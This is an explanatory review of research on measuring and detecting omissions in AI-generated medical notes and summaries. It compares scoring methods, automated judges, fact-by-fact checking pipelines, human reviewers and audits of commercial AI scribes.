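A *nugget list* needs only one assessor, who lists the facts that a good answer should contain and marks each one as vital or merely acceptable. The Text Retrieval Conference, which runs contests for search systems, used such lists in the 2000s to score answers to questions. Only vital nuggets counted towards recall, but an answer could be longer before losing precision if it included an acceptable one.

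Some recent tests use much shorter lists. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), senior doctors read each patient's original discharge summary and choose three facts that a new summary must not omit, such as a critical diagnosis or an essential follow-up. They can start from a model's suggestions. Ten language models then check whether the new summary contains each fact and whether it contradicts any of them. A list this short takes little of the doctors' time, and nobody is likely to dispute its items. But a summary can include all three facts and still omit an allergy. The doctors also can't choose a fact that is missing from the original summary unless they know it from elsewhere.

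Even counting facts requires judgment. A description of a two-year-old girl coming in to recheck her weight, breathing and diet contains "(arguably) 4 facts", according to the evaluator instructions in *Towards objectively evaluating the quality of generated medical summaries* (2021). Someone who counted her age and sex separately would get five. If a summary left out her diet, its recall would be 0.75 by the first count and 0.80 by the second.

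### MED-OMIT

Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues (2023), in *MED-OMIT*, weight each missing fact by how much it could affect a diagnosis. The record they test is the part of a doctor's note that covers the patient's symptoms and history. GPT-4 carries out the steps:

1. It extracts a list of facts from the conversation.
2. It checks which of them are missing from the note. A fact counts as missing even if only part of it is gone, such as "severe" in "severe pain".
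3. It reads the conversation and lists up to ten possible diagnoses, including unlikely ones.
4. It rates each fact as critical, important or other, in light of those diagnoses. Omitting a fact costs 1, 0.5 or 0.1 point respectively.
5. For each diagnosis, it groups the facts that point to the same underlying process, such as inflammation.

The grouping matters because some facts are evidence for the same diagnosis. If pain and swelling at the same joint both suggest inflammation, a doctor who reads about only one of them can still suspect it. The penalty for omitting each fact in a group of two is therefore 1/2. If a single fact is the only evidence for a diagnosis, the penalty for omitting it is 1, however unlikely the diagnosis is. For example, having eaten iceberg lettuce would normally be trivial, but it could be the only clue to a Listeria infection.

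A missing fact costs whichever penalty is highest, and the score for the note is the sum over all missing facts. With *i* for the importance penalty of a fact and |S| for the number of facts in each group it belongs to,

$$\text{score} = \sum_{\text{missing facts}} \max\left(i,\ \frac{1}{|S_1|},\ \frac{1}{|S_2|},\ \dots\right)$$

In one example, a 49-year-old woman with a history of heart failure had been feeling tired and dizzy. The note omitted that her hemoglobin was low (1 point), her heart function was slightly reduced (0.5), she had visited Vermont, she had eaten two cheeseburgers there, and she had no shortness of breath or trouble lying flat (0.1 each for the last three). The total is 1.8, whereas a plain count would be five and would give the cheeseburgers the same weight as the low hemoglobin, which could explain her tiredness.

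The weights are only as good as GPT-4's judgment. Breathlessness when lying flat is a common sign that heart failure is getting worse, so its absence seems to deserve more weight than a trip to Vermont. The method is also designed for diagnosis. A penicillin allergy may not support or rule out any of the diagnoses, so omitting it could carry a penalty of just 0.1, even though the omission could lead a doctor to prescribe a dangerous drug. Versions for treatment decisions or AI agents' logs would need different weights.

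Schumacher and colleagues developed the method at Curai Health, a healthcare company. Three doctors checked a sample of 330 facts, and the researchers report that the doctors broadly agreed with the method. Of the models tested as note writers, GPT-4 did best, closely followed by GPT-4o, but the researchers caution that GPT-4 may have had an advantage because it also did the scoring. For the larger models, the number of omissions did not correlate with ROUGE or with BERTScore, which compares the meaning of words in a summary with those in a reference summary.

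### COVERAGE-TRACE

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, look for omissions by changing the source instead of reading the summary. A language model can calculate how probable a text is, word by word, after a given source. If the source contains "nearly three quarters of primary schools performed well", a summary that mentions three quarters is fairly probable. Changing the source to "two thirds" makes that summary less probable, but a summary that doesn't mention the schools should be about as probable as before.

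The method first calculates the average log probability of the summary S, which has T tokens (words or parts of words), given the source X:

$$\ell(S \mid X) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(s_t \mid X, s_{<t})$$

It then repeats the calculation with up to three altered versions of the source, each with a different replacement for the fact, and takes the average drop:

$$\Delta = \ell(S \mid X) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell(S \mid X_k)$$

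A large drop suggests that the summary contains the fact, and a small one suggests that it doesn't. Dividing by T means that the same fact produces a smaller drop in a longer summary. If changing the fact lowers the total log probability by 2, the drop is 0.04 for a 50-token summary but 0.01 for a 200-token one. A threshold that works for short summaries may therefore fail for long ones.

Karkehabadi and colleagues tested this on 80 pairs of summaries from a collection of meeting transcripts. The summaries in each pair were identical except that one omitted a fact, such as a quantity or the reason for a decision. Four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters scored the summaries. The results are given as the area under the curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a random summary without the fact scores higher for omission than a random summary with it, so guessing gives 0.5.

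| Change to the source | AUROC across the four models |
|---|---|
| Replace the fact, average over several replacements | 0.764–0.825 |
| Replace the fact once | 0.713–0.779 |
| Delete the fact | 0.731–0.787 |
| Delete something unrelated | 0.493–0.527 |
| Use replacements that belong to a different fact | 0.533–0.553 |
| Replace the fact once, minus the effect of merely rewording it | 0.591–0.624 |

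The best of the other methods, an entailment check on the fact, scored 0.640. Changing something unrelated in the source had almost no effect, so the score depends on the fact in question. Deleting the fact worked about as well as replacing it once, and would save testers from writing plausible alternatives.

The score also depends on wording. Rewording the fact without changing its meaning made the summaries less probable too, and subtracting this effect removed most of the method's advantage. A summary that worded a fact differently could therefore appear to omit it. The method may be useful as a second check, but it isn't accurate enough to rely on alone.

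It also needs someone to name the fact in advance, so it still requires an answer key. The researchers gave the models at most 3,500 characters of each source, which is far less text than most meeting transcripts or agent logs contain.

Oukelmoun, Semmar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Omissions in LLM-Generated Medical Summaries*, present a method designed to work without an answer key. It converts the words of the source and the summary into numbers that reflect their meaning, then checks for unusual patterns. The method needs little computing power, and they report satisfactory results on French medical texts. Karkehabadi and colleagues adapted it to English and tested it on their own pairs, where it scored 0.501, no better than guessing. This may not be a fair test of the original, because they changed the method and used it to look for one specific fact.

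### Errors in the answer key

Many tests use a note written by a clinician as the answer key. Fox and colleagues checked 98 such notes from two public collections, PriMock57 and ACI-Bench, against the consultation transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the average was 10.7 per note in PriMock57 and 7.1 in ACI-Bench. In PriMock57, 56% of all discrepancies, including minor ones, were missing facts, and a third were critical.

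Fox and colleagues work for Composo, a company that runs automated judges of this kind, so they have a commercial interest in how people test medical notes. They used the audit to justify building their own benchmark, on which they found that judges detect false statements far more reliably than omissions. They have released the benchmark and the judgments, so others can check their work.

An accurate record can score poorly when the answer key is faulty. Suppose a consultation establishes 20 facts that matter, and the clinician's note, which serves as the key, has 14 of them right, gets two wrong and leaves out four. An AI note with all 20 facts right would match only 14 of the 16 facts in the key, giving it a recall of 0.88 and a precision of 0.70. A note that copied the clinician's mistakes and omissions would score 1 on both.

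The audit also casts doubt on one MED-OMIT result, the lack of correlation between omissions and ROUGE or BERTScore. Schumacher and colleagues used ACI-Bench notes as the references for both scores, so errors in the notes may partly explain the result, along with the weaknesses of the scores.

A clinician's summary can also contain true information that the AI never had. Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026), in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, extracted 33,522 facts from doctors' discharge summaries for 200 hospital admissions. A model found support for only 18.8% of them in the patients' earlier notes. The rest may still be true, because doctors learn things at the bedside and make decisions on the day of discharge, and the database mostly lacks notes from outside intensive care. But an AI that writes a summary from the earlier notes can't be expected to include these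 facts.

The choice of key changes the results enormously:

| Answer key | Number of facts | Included by Llama-3.3-70B | Included by Med42-v2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the doctors' summaries | 33,522 | 8% | 10% |
| Only facts with support in the notes | 6,301 | 33% | 43% |

The 33% and 43% are the fairer measures of recall, because a record can omit only what its source establishes. However, they rely on a model to find support for each fact in the source. If that model missed some support, the sources established more facts than the shorter key lists.

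Fox and colleagues avoid both problems by building the key from the transcript. One model extracts the facts without seeing the clinician's note, and three others check the list. They tested the extraction on consultations they had written themselves, so they already knew the facts. In the 27 of 30 extractions that passed the model checks, it recovered 646 of 650 facts. Real consultations may be messier than scripted ones, but when the source is a transcript or a log, building the key from it is a better starting point than using a clinician's note.

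Even with a good key, it can be hard for a checker to decide whether a fact is missing, because notes repeat facts. Fox and colleagues found that 32% of the facts in their corrected notes appeared in more than one place. When they tried to remove a fact completely, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. The rest failed mostly because the fact was still there in some other form or the note no longer read naturally. A checker that looks only at an empty allergy field could report an omission when the allergy is in the treatment plan.

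### Grading how much each fact matters

Recall on critical facts depends on who decides what is critical. *CARE* (2026) has separate labels for whether a statement is supported and whether its content is essential, relevant or neither, but someone still has to apply them consistently. A common measure of consistency is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If two graders agree on a share *a* of the facts and would agree on a share *c* by chance,

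$$\kappa = \frac{a-c}{1-c}$$

A kappa of 0 is what chance alone would give, and 1 is perfect agreement.

When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of the same facts without written rules, their agreement (kappa) was only 0.18. With a written rubric, two models reached 0.66. If chance agreement were 40%, the models would have agreed on 51% of the facts without the rubric and 80% with it.

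The rubric may not explain all of this improvement, because either of two other differences could have affected agreement. The graders without the rubric were successive models from one family and graded 171 facts, while the graders with it were models from different families and graded 683. The rubric did clearly change the grades, since the same family's grades with and without it agreed at a kappa of only 0.39. It also made the models grade more severely.

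A score can change a lot depending on which facts the grader counts as critical. The note scored earlier had three of its five critical facts right, or 0.60. If another grader also counted five of the other correctly recorded facts as critical, it would have eight of ten right, or 0.80.

Human graders using the rubric agreed fairly well with the existing grades. A clinician outside the study graded 12 findings from real scribe notes, and a doctor on the team graded another 20. They matched the existing grades on 25 of the 32 findings and were never more than one grade off.

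The two models still disagreed on 93 of the 613 facts behind the main tests, and Fox and colleagues used the lower grade each time. This keeps doubtful cases out of the critical category, which makes sense for a benchmark that reports how well judges detect critical omissions. A hospital deciding whether a scribe is safe might prefer the higher grade, so that it doesn't overlook the omission of a fact that one model considered critical.

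## Which errors do human and automated reviewers catch?

An error does less damage if a reviewer catches it before anyone relies on the record. Roberts and colleagues argue that reviewers have a way to catch false statements but not omissions. Many clinical tools link each statement to the note it came from, so a doctor who doubts a diagnosis can open the link and check. An omission has no link, and the only complete check is to read the patient's whole record, which uses up the time the tool was meant to save.

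Clinicians may not be looking for omissions either. Roberts and colleagues describe an unfinished interview study in which all eight clinicians interviewed so far brought up hallucinations, but none had thought seriously about omissions until the interviewer asked. The researchers know of no large study of how omissions in clinical AI tools affect patients, so their argument rests mainly on reasoning about how people check records.

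### What source links can do

A link helps a reader catch a false statement only if the reader opens it. Roberts and colleagues concede that few readers open links, but they give no figure. Suppose a summary has 20 linked statements, one of them false, and a doctor opens two links at random. She has a 10% chance of opening the link for the false statement, and she then has to notice that the passage doesn't support it. If the false statement is an invented referral, no passage supports it, so the link is either missing or leads to something else, which is a clue for a reader who checks.

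Links to the source make checking much less work. A doctor about to act on one statement can check just that statement, and checking all 20 statements means reading 20 short passages. But links don't help her find an allergy that the summary omits and she doesn't already know about. To find it, she would have to compare the summary with the whole source, which is usually many times longer.

Some omissions are easier to spot, such as an empty allergy field or an instruction to "increase the dose" that gives no number. Templates with required fields help because they make gaps visible, but only for the kinds of fact the designer expected. If a patient mentions in passing that she has stopped taking her tablets, the template may have no field for it.

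An automated reviewer can read the whole source every time, so reading time limits it much less than it limits a person. If omissions were hard to find only because people are busy, automated reviewers should find them about as easily as false statements.

### Finding missing lines

Language models don't reliably catch omissions, even when the task is simple. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines missing, and asked them to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, had an average F1 score of 71%, and GPT-4.1 had 49%. No model scored above 40% on the code changes.

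Three of the models also did the reverse task, finding lines from *Harry Potter* that the researchers had inserted into poems and code. They scored about 99.5% on the poems and at least 86% on the code. On average, their scores were about 57 points lower for missing lines than for inserted ones. The gap is probably smaller in real records, because a line about wizards is easier to spot in code than a wrong but plausible dose is in a medical note.

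The models did worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suggest that when many lines are removed, several are often consecutive, and a model can copy them out as one passage. This is a problem for reviewing good records, which have only a few scattered gaps.

The researchers attribute these errors to attention, the mechanism a language model uses to draw on earlier parts of its input. Attention works by matching against words in the input, and a missing line has no words to match. When the researchers put a placeholder at each gap, scores rose by 35.7% on average. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the placeholders also showed where the gaps were and how many lines to list. A reviewer can't use the same fix, because inserting the placeholders requires knowing what is missing.

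Ordinary software that compares two files line by line would find every missing line in these tests. If a copy of a log is supposed to match the original exactly, that software is a better choice than a language model. It can't check a summary, though, because a summary is worded differently from the original.

The models in *AbsenceBench* date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. In 2026, Fox and colleagues tested newer models on a harder task that used medical notes instead of edited copies.

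### Judging medical notes

Fox and colleagues made 500 pairs of notes. In each pair, one note was complete and accurate as far as their checks could establish, and the other was the same note with one planted error. The main test used 495 pairs, of which 293 had an omission, 95 an added statement and 107 an altered statement. The judges could read the consultation transcript.

The researchers tried eight judge designs, covering every combination of three choices. The judge could check only whether the transcript supported the note ("support"), or also whether the note left out anything important ("support and completeness"). It could answer yes or no, or give a score from 0 to 10. It could answer once, or eight times with the answers combined. All eight designs used the same GPT-family model with reasoning switched off.

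They measured *paired discrimination*, which is how often the judge scored the faulty note below the sound one, counting ties as half:

$$D = \Pr(\text{faulty} < \text{sound}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(\text{faulty} = \text{sound})$$

A judge that guesses or gives every note the same score gets 0.5. The judge design that did best on omissions scored the faulty note lower in 43% of pairs and gave both notes the same score in 41%, so its result was 0.43 plus half of 0.41, or about 0.63.

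| What the judge checks | Answer | Times asked | D, commission errors | D, omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Sound notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
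| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Every design was much better at detecting commission errors (0.79 to 0.94) than omissions (0.50 to 0.63). The four designs that checked for completeness as well as support did little better on omissions than those told to check only for support, which could be expected to miss them. Even for critical omissions, the best design reached only 0.68.

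Paired discrimination is also an easier test than real use, because a hospital has only one version of each note. The last two columns show how often the judge flagged notes when it saw them one at a time. The best design flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the sound ones, a difference that could be due to chance. None of the eight met Fox and colleagues' standard for a usable judge, which is to flag at most 10% of sound notes and to flag notes with omissions more often than sound ones, by more than chance would explain.

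The result for commission errors also holds on outside data. On 300 texts from MEDEC, a collection of medical texts in which physicians labeled the errors, the best design caught 51% of the faulty texts at a false-alarm rate of 10%. The researchers found no suitable outside collection for omissions, so the omission result depends on their own answer key.

Fox and colleagues report that other groups have reached similar results. In *Judging is not enumerating* (2026), models reviewing lists of acceptable answers caught wrongly inserted items six to seven times as often as missing ones. A study of replies from mental-health chatbots found the opposite, but it used a different task and a score that depends on how common each error is.

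### Remedies that failed

Most attempts to improve the judges changed their *operating point*, the pair of detection and false-alarm rates, without making them better at telling faulty notes from sound ones. The clearest case is asking about completeness. This mostly led a judge that answered yes or no once to flag more notes of both kinds, raising its detection rate from 9.6% to 40.3% and its false-alarm rate from 8.9% to 31.8%.

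By contrast, asking for a score made the judge flag fewer notes of both kinds. Asking eight times reduced ties but added only about 0.04 to paired discrimination on average. All three changes together raised the result for omissions from 0.50 to 0.63.

Rewording the instructions helped in one case. A judge that the researchers' company uses in its own product had an instruction that omissions are not errors. Deleting the instruction lowered the detection rate from 16.4% to 13.1%, while replacing it with an instruction to report clinically significant omissions raised the rate to 25.6%. The false-alarm rate stayed at 12.1% throughout. Even with the new instruction, the judge missed about three-quarters of the notes with omissions and flagged too many sound notes to count as usable.

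The researchers also used an optimizer called GEPA to rewrite the prompts. It runs a prompt on examples, has a model review the errors and write a new version, and keeps the versions that score better. One new prompt scored 5.2 points higher than the original on paired discrimination in the 20 consultations used to choose it, but 2.3 points lower in 47 new ones. Testing it only on the first 20 would have made it look like an improvement.

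The main instruction in an earlier winning prompt from the same optimizer was to make a mental list of the important facts in the transcript, then check whether the note contained each one. The prompt did poorly in the original test, flagging 23.0% of notes with omissions and 21.9% of sound ones. But the judge had reasoning switched off and at most 1,024 tokens for its answer, so it had no room to follow the instruction. With reasoning switched on, the same prompt was one of the two methods that worked.

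### Checking one fact at a time

"Is anything missing?" gives a judge nothing specific to look for. "Does the note mention the patient's allergy to clindamycin?" does, and the judge can answer it by searching the note. To ask the second kind of question, someone first has to list the facts. Fox and colleagues built a pipeline that does this in several steps:

1. A model reads only the transcript and lists the important facts, about 39 per consultation.
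2. Another model removes facts that are duplicates or lack support, then grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. The judge reads the note and decides whether each fact is fully there, partly there or absent. It doesn't see the grades, which might influence how hard it looks.
4. For each fact marked absent, a model looks again. It can overrule the judge only by quoting the words in the note that contain the fact.
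5. The system flags the note if any critical fact is still absent.

The fourth step overruled about a quarter of the findings that a fact was absent but hardly changed which notes the system flagged. The fifth matters much more. With about 38 facts on the list, losing one lowers the share of facts in the note by less than three percentage points. Sound notes also lack a few facts, so an average makes them hard to distinguish from notes with omissions. On 151 pairs the researchers had set aside, averaging the verdicts caught 7.6% of the notes with omissions at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. Applying the rule about critical facts to the same verdicts caught 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

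On all 495 pairs, the pipeline caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and flagged 2.7% of the sound ones. The single prompt from the optimizer, with reasoning switched on, caught 36.9% and flagged 6.2%. For critical omissions, the pipeline's detection rate was 39.7% and the single prompt's was 58.9%.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 notes have an omission like those in the test. The pipeline would flag 49 of these 200 notes and miss 151. It would also flag 22 sound notes. The single prompt would flag 74 of the 200 and miss 126. It would also flag 50 sound notes, but most of its flags would still be correct.

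The single prompt also costs less, at about $0.05 a note instead of $0.45. Its detection rate comes from a majority vote of three runs. Single runs caught slightly more omissions, with false-alarm rates between 6.2% and 9.8%. The pipeline's flags are more useful to a reader because each one includes the missing fact, a grade for its importance and a quote from the transcript, while the single prompt's flag is just a score below 10. The two methods also catch different notes, so running both might be worth the money, but the researchers haven't tested a combined system.

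A flag that names the omitted fact and quotes the source lets a reader check an omission, much as a link lets them check a false statement. This weakens the claim by Roberts and colleagues that omissions have no equivalent to a link. However, readers can check only the omissions that the pipeline finds.

Roberts and colleagues raise another objection to automated checks, which they take from the information-retrieval researcher Ian Soboroff. He argues that a model good enough to judge the output reliably could have produced it. If a model can list the important facts in a consultation, the scribe could use the list to write the note, as CRUCIBLE does with its questions and answers. That might well be the better use of the list. A separate check would still catch listed facts that the scribe left out of the note, but not facts missing from the list.

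### Does the list help, or the extra thinking?

The pipeline might do better than a single short answer simply because it uses more computation. The set-aside pairs allow a comparison, measured by paired discrimination on omissions.

| Judge | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request to check support and completeness | 0.570 | 0.670 |
| The same request, with a list of facts | 0.634 | 0.699 |
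| A detailed prompt about omissions, with eight examples | 0.635 | 0.649 |
| The optimizer's prompt | 0.546 | 0.669 |
| A separate verdict on each fact | 0.786 | Not tested |

Reasoning improved results a lot with some prompts but hardly at all with the detailed one. Even with both reasoning and a list, a judge that gave one overall score did worse than a judge that gave a verdict on each fact without reasoning. The list accounts for about a third of the improvement from 0.570 to 0.786, and the separate verdicts account for the rest.

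The evidence for the single prompt is weaker. With reasoning switched on, the plain request did as well as the optimizer's prompt (0.670 and 0.669), so the instruction to list the facts may have added nothing beyond what reasoning would have achieved. The optimizer's prompt was usable because it gave nearly all sound notes exactly 10 out of 10, so any lower score could serve as a flag. The researchers didn't test whether the plain request would do the same.

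Reasoning also improved the detection of commission errors, so the gap between the two kinds of error grew. These pairs contained only 20 commission errors, enough to suggest the direction of the effect but not its size.

The pipeline and the method that Fox and colleagues used to build their test both start by listing facts from the transcript, which could give the pipeline an unfair advantage. Two findings suggest that this advantage doesn't fully explain the pipeline's results. A much cruder fact-by-fact method, with different prompts, did about as well on paired discrimination. Also, a physician reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best plain judge disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which, and agreed with the pipeline every time. However, the physician was a co-author who had helped design the study.

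The crude method listed about 62 facts per consultation and flagged any note that didn't fully cover all of them. It therefore flagged 98.7% of the sound notes, so the flags were useless even though the underlying signal was good.

Checking a note against a list of facts from the transcript can miss false statements, because a note can contain every fact on the list and also an invented referral. When the researchers scored the notes by how many facts they covered, the pipeline's paired discrimination was 0.795 on omissions but 0.661 on commission errors, the reverse of the ordinary judges' pattern. A system that relies on such a list therefore needs a second judge to check the note's own statements. The single prompt includes both checks and reached 0.978 on commission errors.

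### Facts that appear somewhere else in the note

In 57 of the 293 omission pairs, the researchers removed a fact from its main place but left a full restatement elsewhere. For example, one note's examination section no longer included an important finding, but the doctor's impression still referred to it. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 notes, and the single prompt flagged four (7%), about the same as its false-alarm rate.

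The question causes this failure, because a judge that looks for a fact anywhere in the note and finds it is correct to answer that the fact is present. These notes arguably have no omission, and excluding them would raise the detection rates to 30.5% for the pipeline and 44.1% for the single prompt.

Fox and colleagues reply that the surviving mention is usually in the wrong place: it was under a different heading in 55 of the 61 such pairs in their collection. A doctor who reads only the examination section would miss the finding, but one who reads the whole note would probably see it, because in 37 of the 61 pairs it was in the assessment and plan, which is hard to overlook. The error is closer to misfiling than to omission, and how much it matters depends on how people read the record. The researchers suggest checking each section separately and counting a fact in the wrong section as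 missing from the right one.

### On notes from real products

The judges' error rates on planted errors didn't hold for real notes. Fox and colleagues ran the judges on 261 notes from the three commercial scribes in their earlier census. A panel of models had verified an omission in 87 of these notes, and repeated searches had found no error in the other 174.

| Judge | Notes with a verified omission flagged | Notes with no known error flagged |
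|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight plain designs | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Pipeline | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt | 85.1% | 44.2% |

The detection rates look much better than before, but the false-alarm rates are far too high. Real notes are less complete than the repaired notes in the test. The pipeline checked about the same number of facts in each, but found an average of 2.0 missing per real note, compared with 1.1 per repaired note. Some of the false alarms may therefore be correct. The 174 notes had no known errors, but if the pipeline flagged an omission that the earlier searches had missed, it would count as a false alarm here.

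Changing the single prompt's threshold from 10 to 8 cut its false-alarm rate to 5.2% and its detection rate to 32.2%. It still did better than the plain design, which had a slightly lower detection rate and flagged nearly twice as many of the notes with no known error. But the researchers chose the new threshold on the same notes they tested it on, so it would probably do a little worse on other notes. They didn't adjust the pipeline's rule, so nobody knows whether the pipeline can reach an acceptable false-alarm rate on real notes.

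At the original threshold, the single prompt's false-alarm rate ranged from 30% to 71% across the three products. A hospital that wanted to use the prompt would need people to check a set of notes from its own scribe before it could set a threshold. The pipeline flagged 45 of the 87 notes with a verified omission, and in 34 of those 45 it appeared to name the same fact as the panel. The count of 34 is approximate because the match was based on shared words.

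### A second family of models

All the results so far come from one family of models, but the gap between the two kinds of error remained when Fox and colleagues ran two of the eight designs with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Paired discrimination was 0.95 and 0.96 on commission errors, and 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions.

The new judge was clearly better at detecting omissions when simply asked for one score on support and completeness. It caught about 20% of the notes with omissions, with a false-alarm rate of about 2%, while the first model caught 4.7% with a false-alarm rate of 5.7%. So at least one newer model can detect some omissions without a special method, and the failure of all eight designs doesn't apply to language models in general. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off completely, so some of the difference may come from reasoning and not from the model itself.

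The pipeline also improves less on the plain request when the judge is better. On the set-aside pairs, with Gemini as the judge, the pipeline's rule caught 22.1% of notes with omissions and the plain request caught 16.5%, both at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. With a stricter threshold that flagged every note scoring below 10, the plain request caught 44.9% of the omissions in the full test, at a false-alarm rate of 9.6%. Fox and colleagues warn against relying on this figure, because it depends on the judge giving sound notes a perfect score, and the same kind of threshold failed on real notes.

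### Do people have the same blind spot?

In the most direct test of whether omissions are harder to catch than false statements, Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in AI-written replies to patients and asked physicians to edit the replies before sending them. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the objective errors, according to Fox and colleagues. Many people assume that omissions are harder to catch. *For the Record*, a review of research on voice technology for clinical notes, explains that they may be particularly hard to identify because a reviewer has to recognize what is absent.

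In a small study described in PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians each saw 18 patient messages with draft replies, and four of the drafts contained errors. Epocrates reports that the physicians sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Between 13 and 15 of the 20 did not adequately address the errors, although 75% considered the drafts safe.

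If five of 20 physicians catch an error, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 47%. With a sample this small, a fairly large difference in how often physicians catch omissions and false statements could go unnoticed. Reviewing a reply also differs from checking a summary. A physician can notice that a reply lacks a warning because she knows what a good reply contains, but she can't tell from medical knowledge that a note has left out an allergy if she never heard the patient mention it.

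People seem to catch more errors when they can consult the source. Fox and colleagues cite a 50.4% catch rate for omissions from *CARE*, in which clinicians had the source beside them, and describe it as an optimistic upper bound. In another study they cite, twelve radiologists found an average of 62% of the words missing from reports (range 42% to 92%). That task is easier, because a missing word often spoils the sentence around it. Fox and colleagues give no matching rates for false statements from either study. *For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, but this single figure doesn't show whether reviewers were better at catching one kind of error.

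The reversal in the pipeline's results suggests that the direction of the check matters more than the type of error, so the claim that omissions are inherently harder to see is too strong. Reviewers find false statements by checking the record's claims against the source, and omissions by checking whether the source's contents appear in the record. Most judges and most busy readers start from the record. The physicians in the study by Biro and colleagues had the patient's message but, as Fox and colleagues describe it, no source document to check the reply against. They could therefore do neither check, which may be why they did equally badly on both types of error.

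Starting from the transcript is still more work, so a person with a few minutes per note may find omissions harder to catch than false statements, even if they are no harder to recognize. A better test would plant both kinds of error in the same notes, give every reviewer the transcript, and have half start from the note and half from the transcript.

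## How often does each kind of error occur?

When people audited notes by AI scribes, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of the errors they found. In a census where AI models did the checking, omissions made up 23%. The audits covered different scribes, but much of the gap seems to come from how the checkers looked for errors and what they counted as an error.

### Audits by people

*Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025) tested two commercial scribes. (This is a separate study from the one in which physicians edited replies to patients.) A physician turned transcripts of 11 real outpatient visits into scripts. A researcher playing the patient and a medical resident playing the doctor read each script aloud with the scribe running. Two residents read each script for each product, producing 44 notes. The residents checked the notes for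 errors, and two reviewers sorted the errors into types.

| Type of error | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 55 (83%) | 33 (54%) |
| Addition | 3 (4%) | 7 (11%) |
| Wrong output | 4 (6%) | 6 (10%) |
| Irrelevant or misplaced text | 4 (6%) | 15 (25%) |
| All errors | 66 | 61 |

"Wrong output" is roughly what this text calls an alteration. Irrelevant or misplaced text is usually neither an omission nor a commission error, because the consultation supports it. Excluding that row, omissions make up 89% of product A's errors and 72% of product B's. The two products made almost the same number of errors, but A omitted more and B included more irrelevant or misplaced text. Both were tested using the same procedure, so some of this difference probably comes from the products.

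The other two audits used checklists. In *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024) had ChatGPT-4 write notes from transcripts of simulated visits. According to Fox and colleagues, 86.3% of the errors were omissions, 10.5% were additions and 3.2% were wrong output. The model is long out of date, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

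*Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (Anderson, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) tested five scribes between December 2024 and February 2025, using recordings and checklists from that earlier work. The researchers played 14 recordings to each scribe and graded the notes against a checklist of key facts for each visit. On average, 26.3% of the facts were missing or wrong, and 76.3% of the errors were omissions.

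The four commercial scribes omitted 13–19% of the listed facts and made commission errors on 1–2%. The fifth scribe, which was free, wrote shorter notes (an average of 271 words, compared with 446 to 516 for the others), but they weren't more accurate. It omitted 34% of the facts and made commission errors on 7%.

Anderson and colleagues put about an eighth of the errors in a third category, "partially correct". Excluding those errors would raise the share of omissions to about 88%, close to the figure for ChatGPT-4. The choice of categories can therefore change the share of omissions by more than ten percentage points for the same notes.

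Graders who work from a checklist can miss additions, as automated judges did when given a list of facts. Anderson and colleagues found invented test results, but their percentages cover only the listed facts, so they may understate how often additions occur.

These audits are not fully independent, because Gold and Mohan worked on both checklist studies and Biro co-authored the one by Anderson and colleagues. But other groups report similar patterns. Fox and colleagues cite an audit of four commercial tools in which 71% of errors were omissions. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues, 2025) compared six scribes for primary care and found persistent omissions, even though it rated the notes good to excellent.

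### A census by AI models

Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026, and collected 565 notes. The consultations were recordings with actors, simulated visits from a public collection, and 40 scenarios that the researchers wrote themselves. Models then did the checking:

1. Claude Opus 5 searched every note twelve times, eleven times for a particular kind of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors.
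2. It also rated how important each candidate was. The researchers kept the 5,898 that it rated medium or high.
3. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 each compared these candidates with the full note and transcript. Their instructions were to reject a candidate if they could defensibly do so.
4. When the two disagreed, GPT-5.4 decided.

Only 618 candidates survived. They came from 177 notes, or 31.3% of the total (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%).

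| Type of error | Share of findings | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 23.1% | 143 |
| Addition | 29.3% | 181 |
| Wrong output | 33.5% | 207 |
| Irrelevant or misplaced text | 7.4% | 46 |
| Unclassified | 6.6% | 41 |

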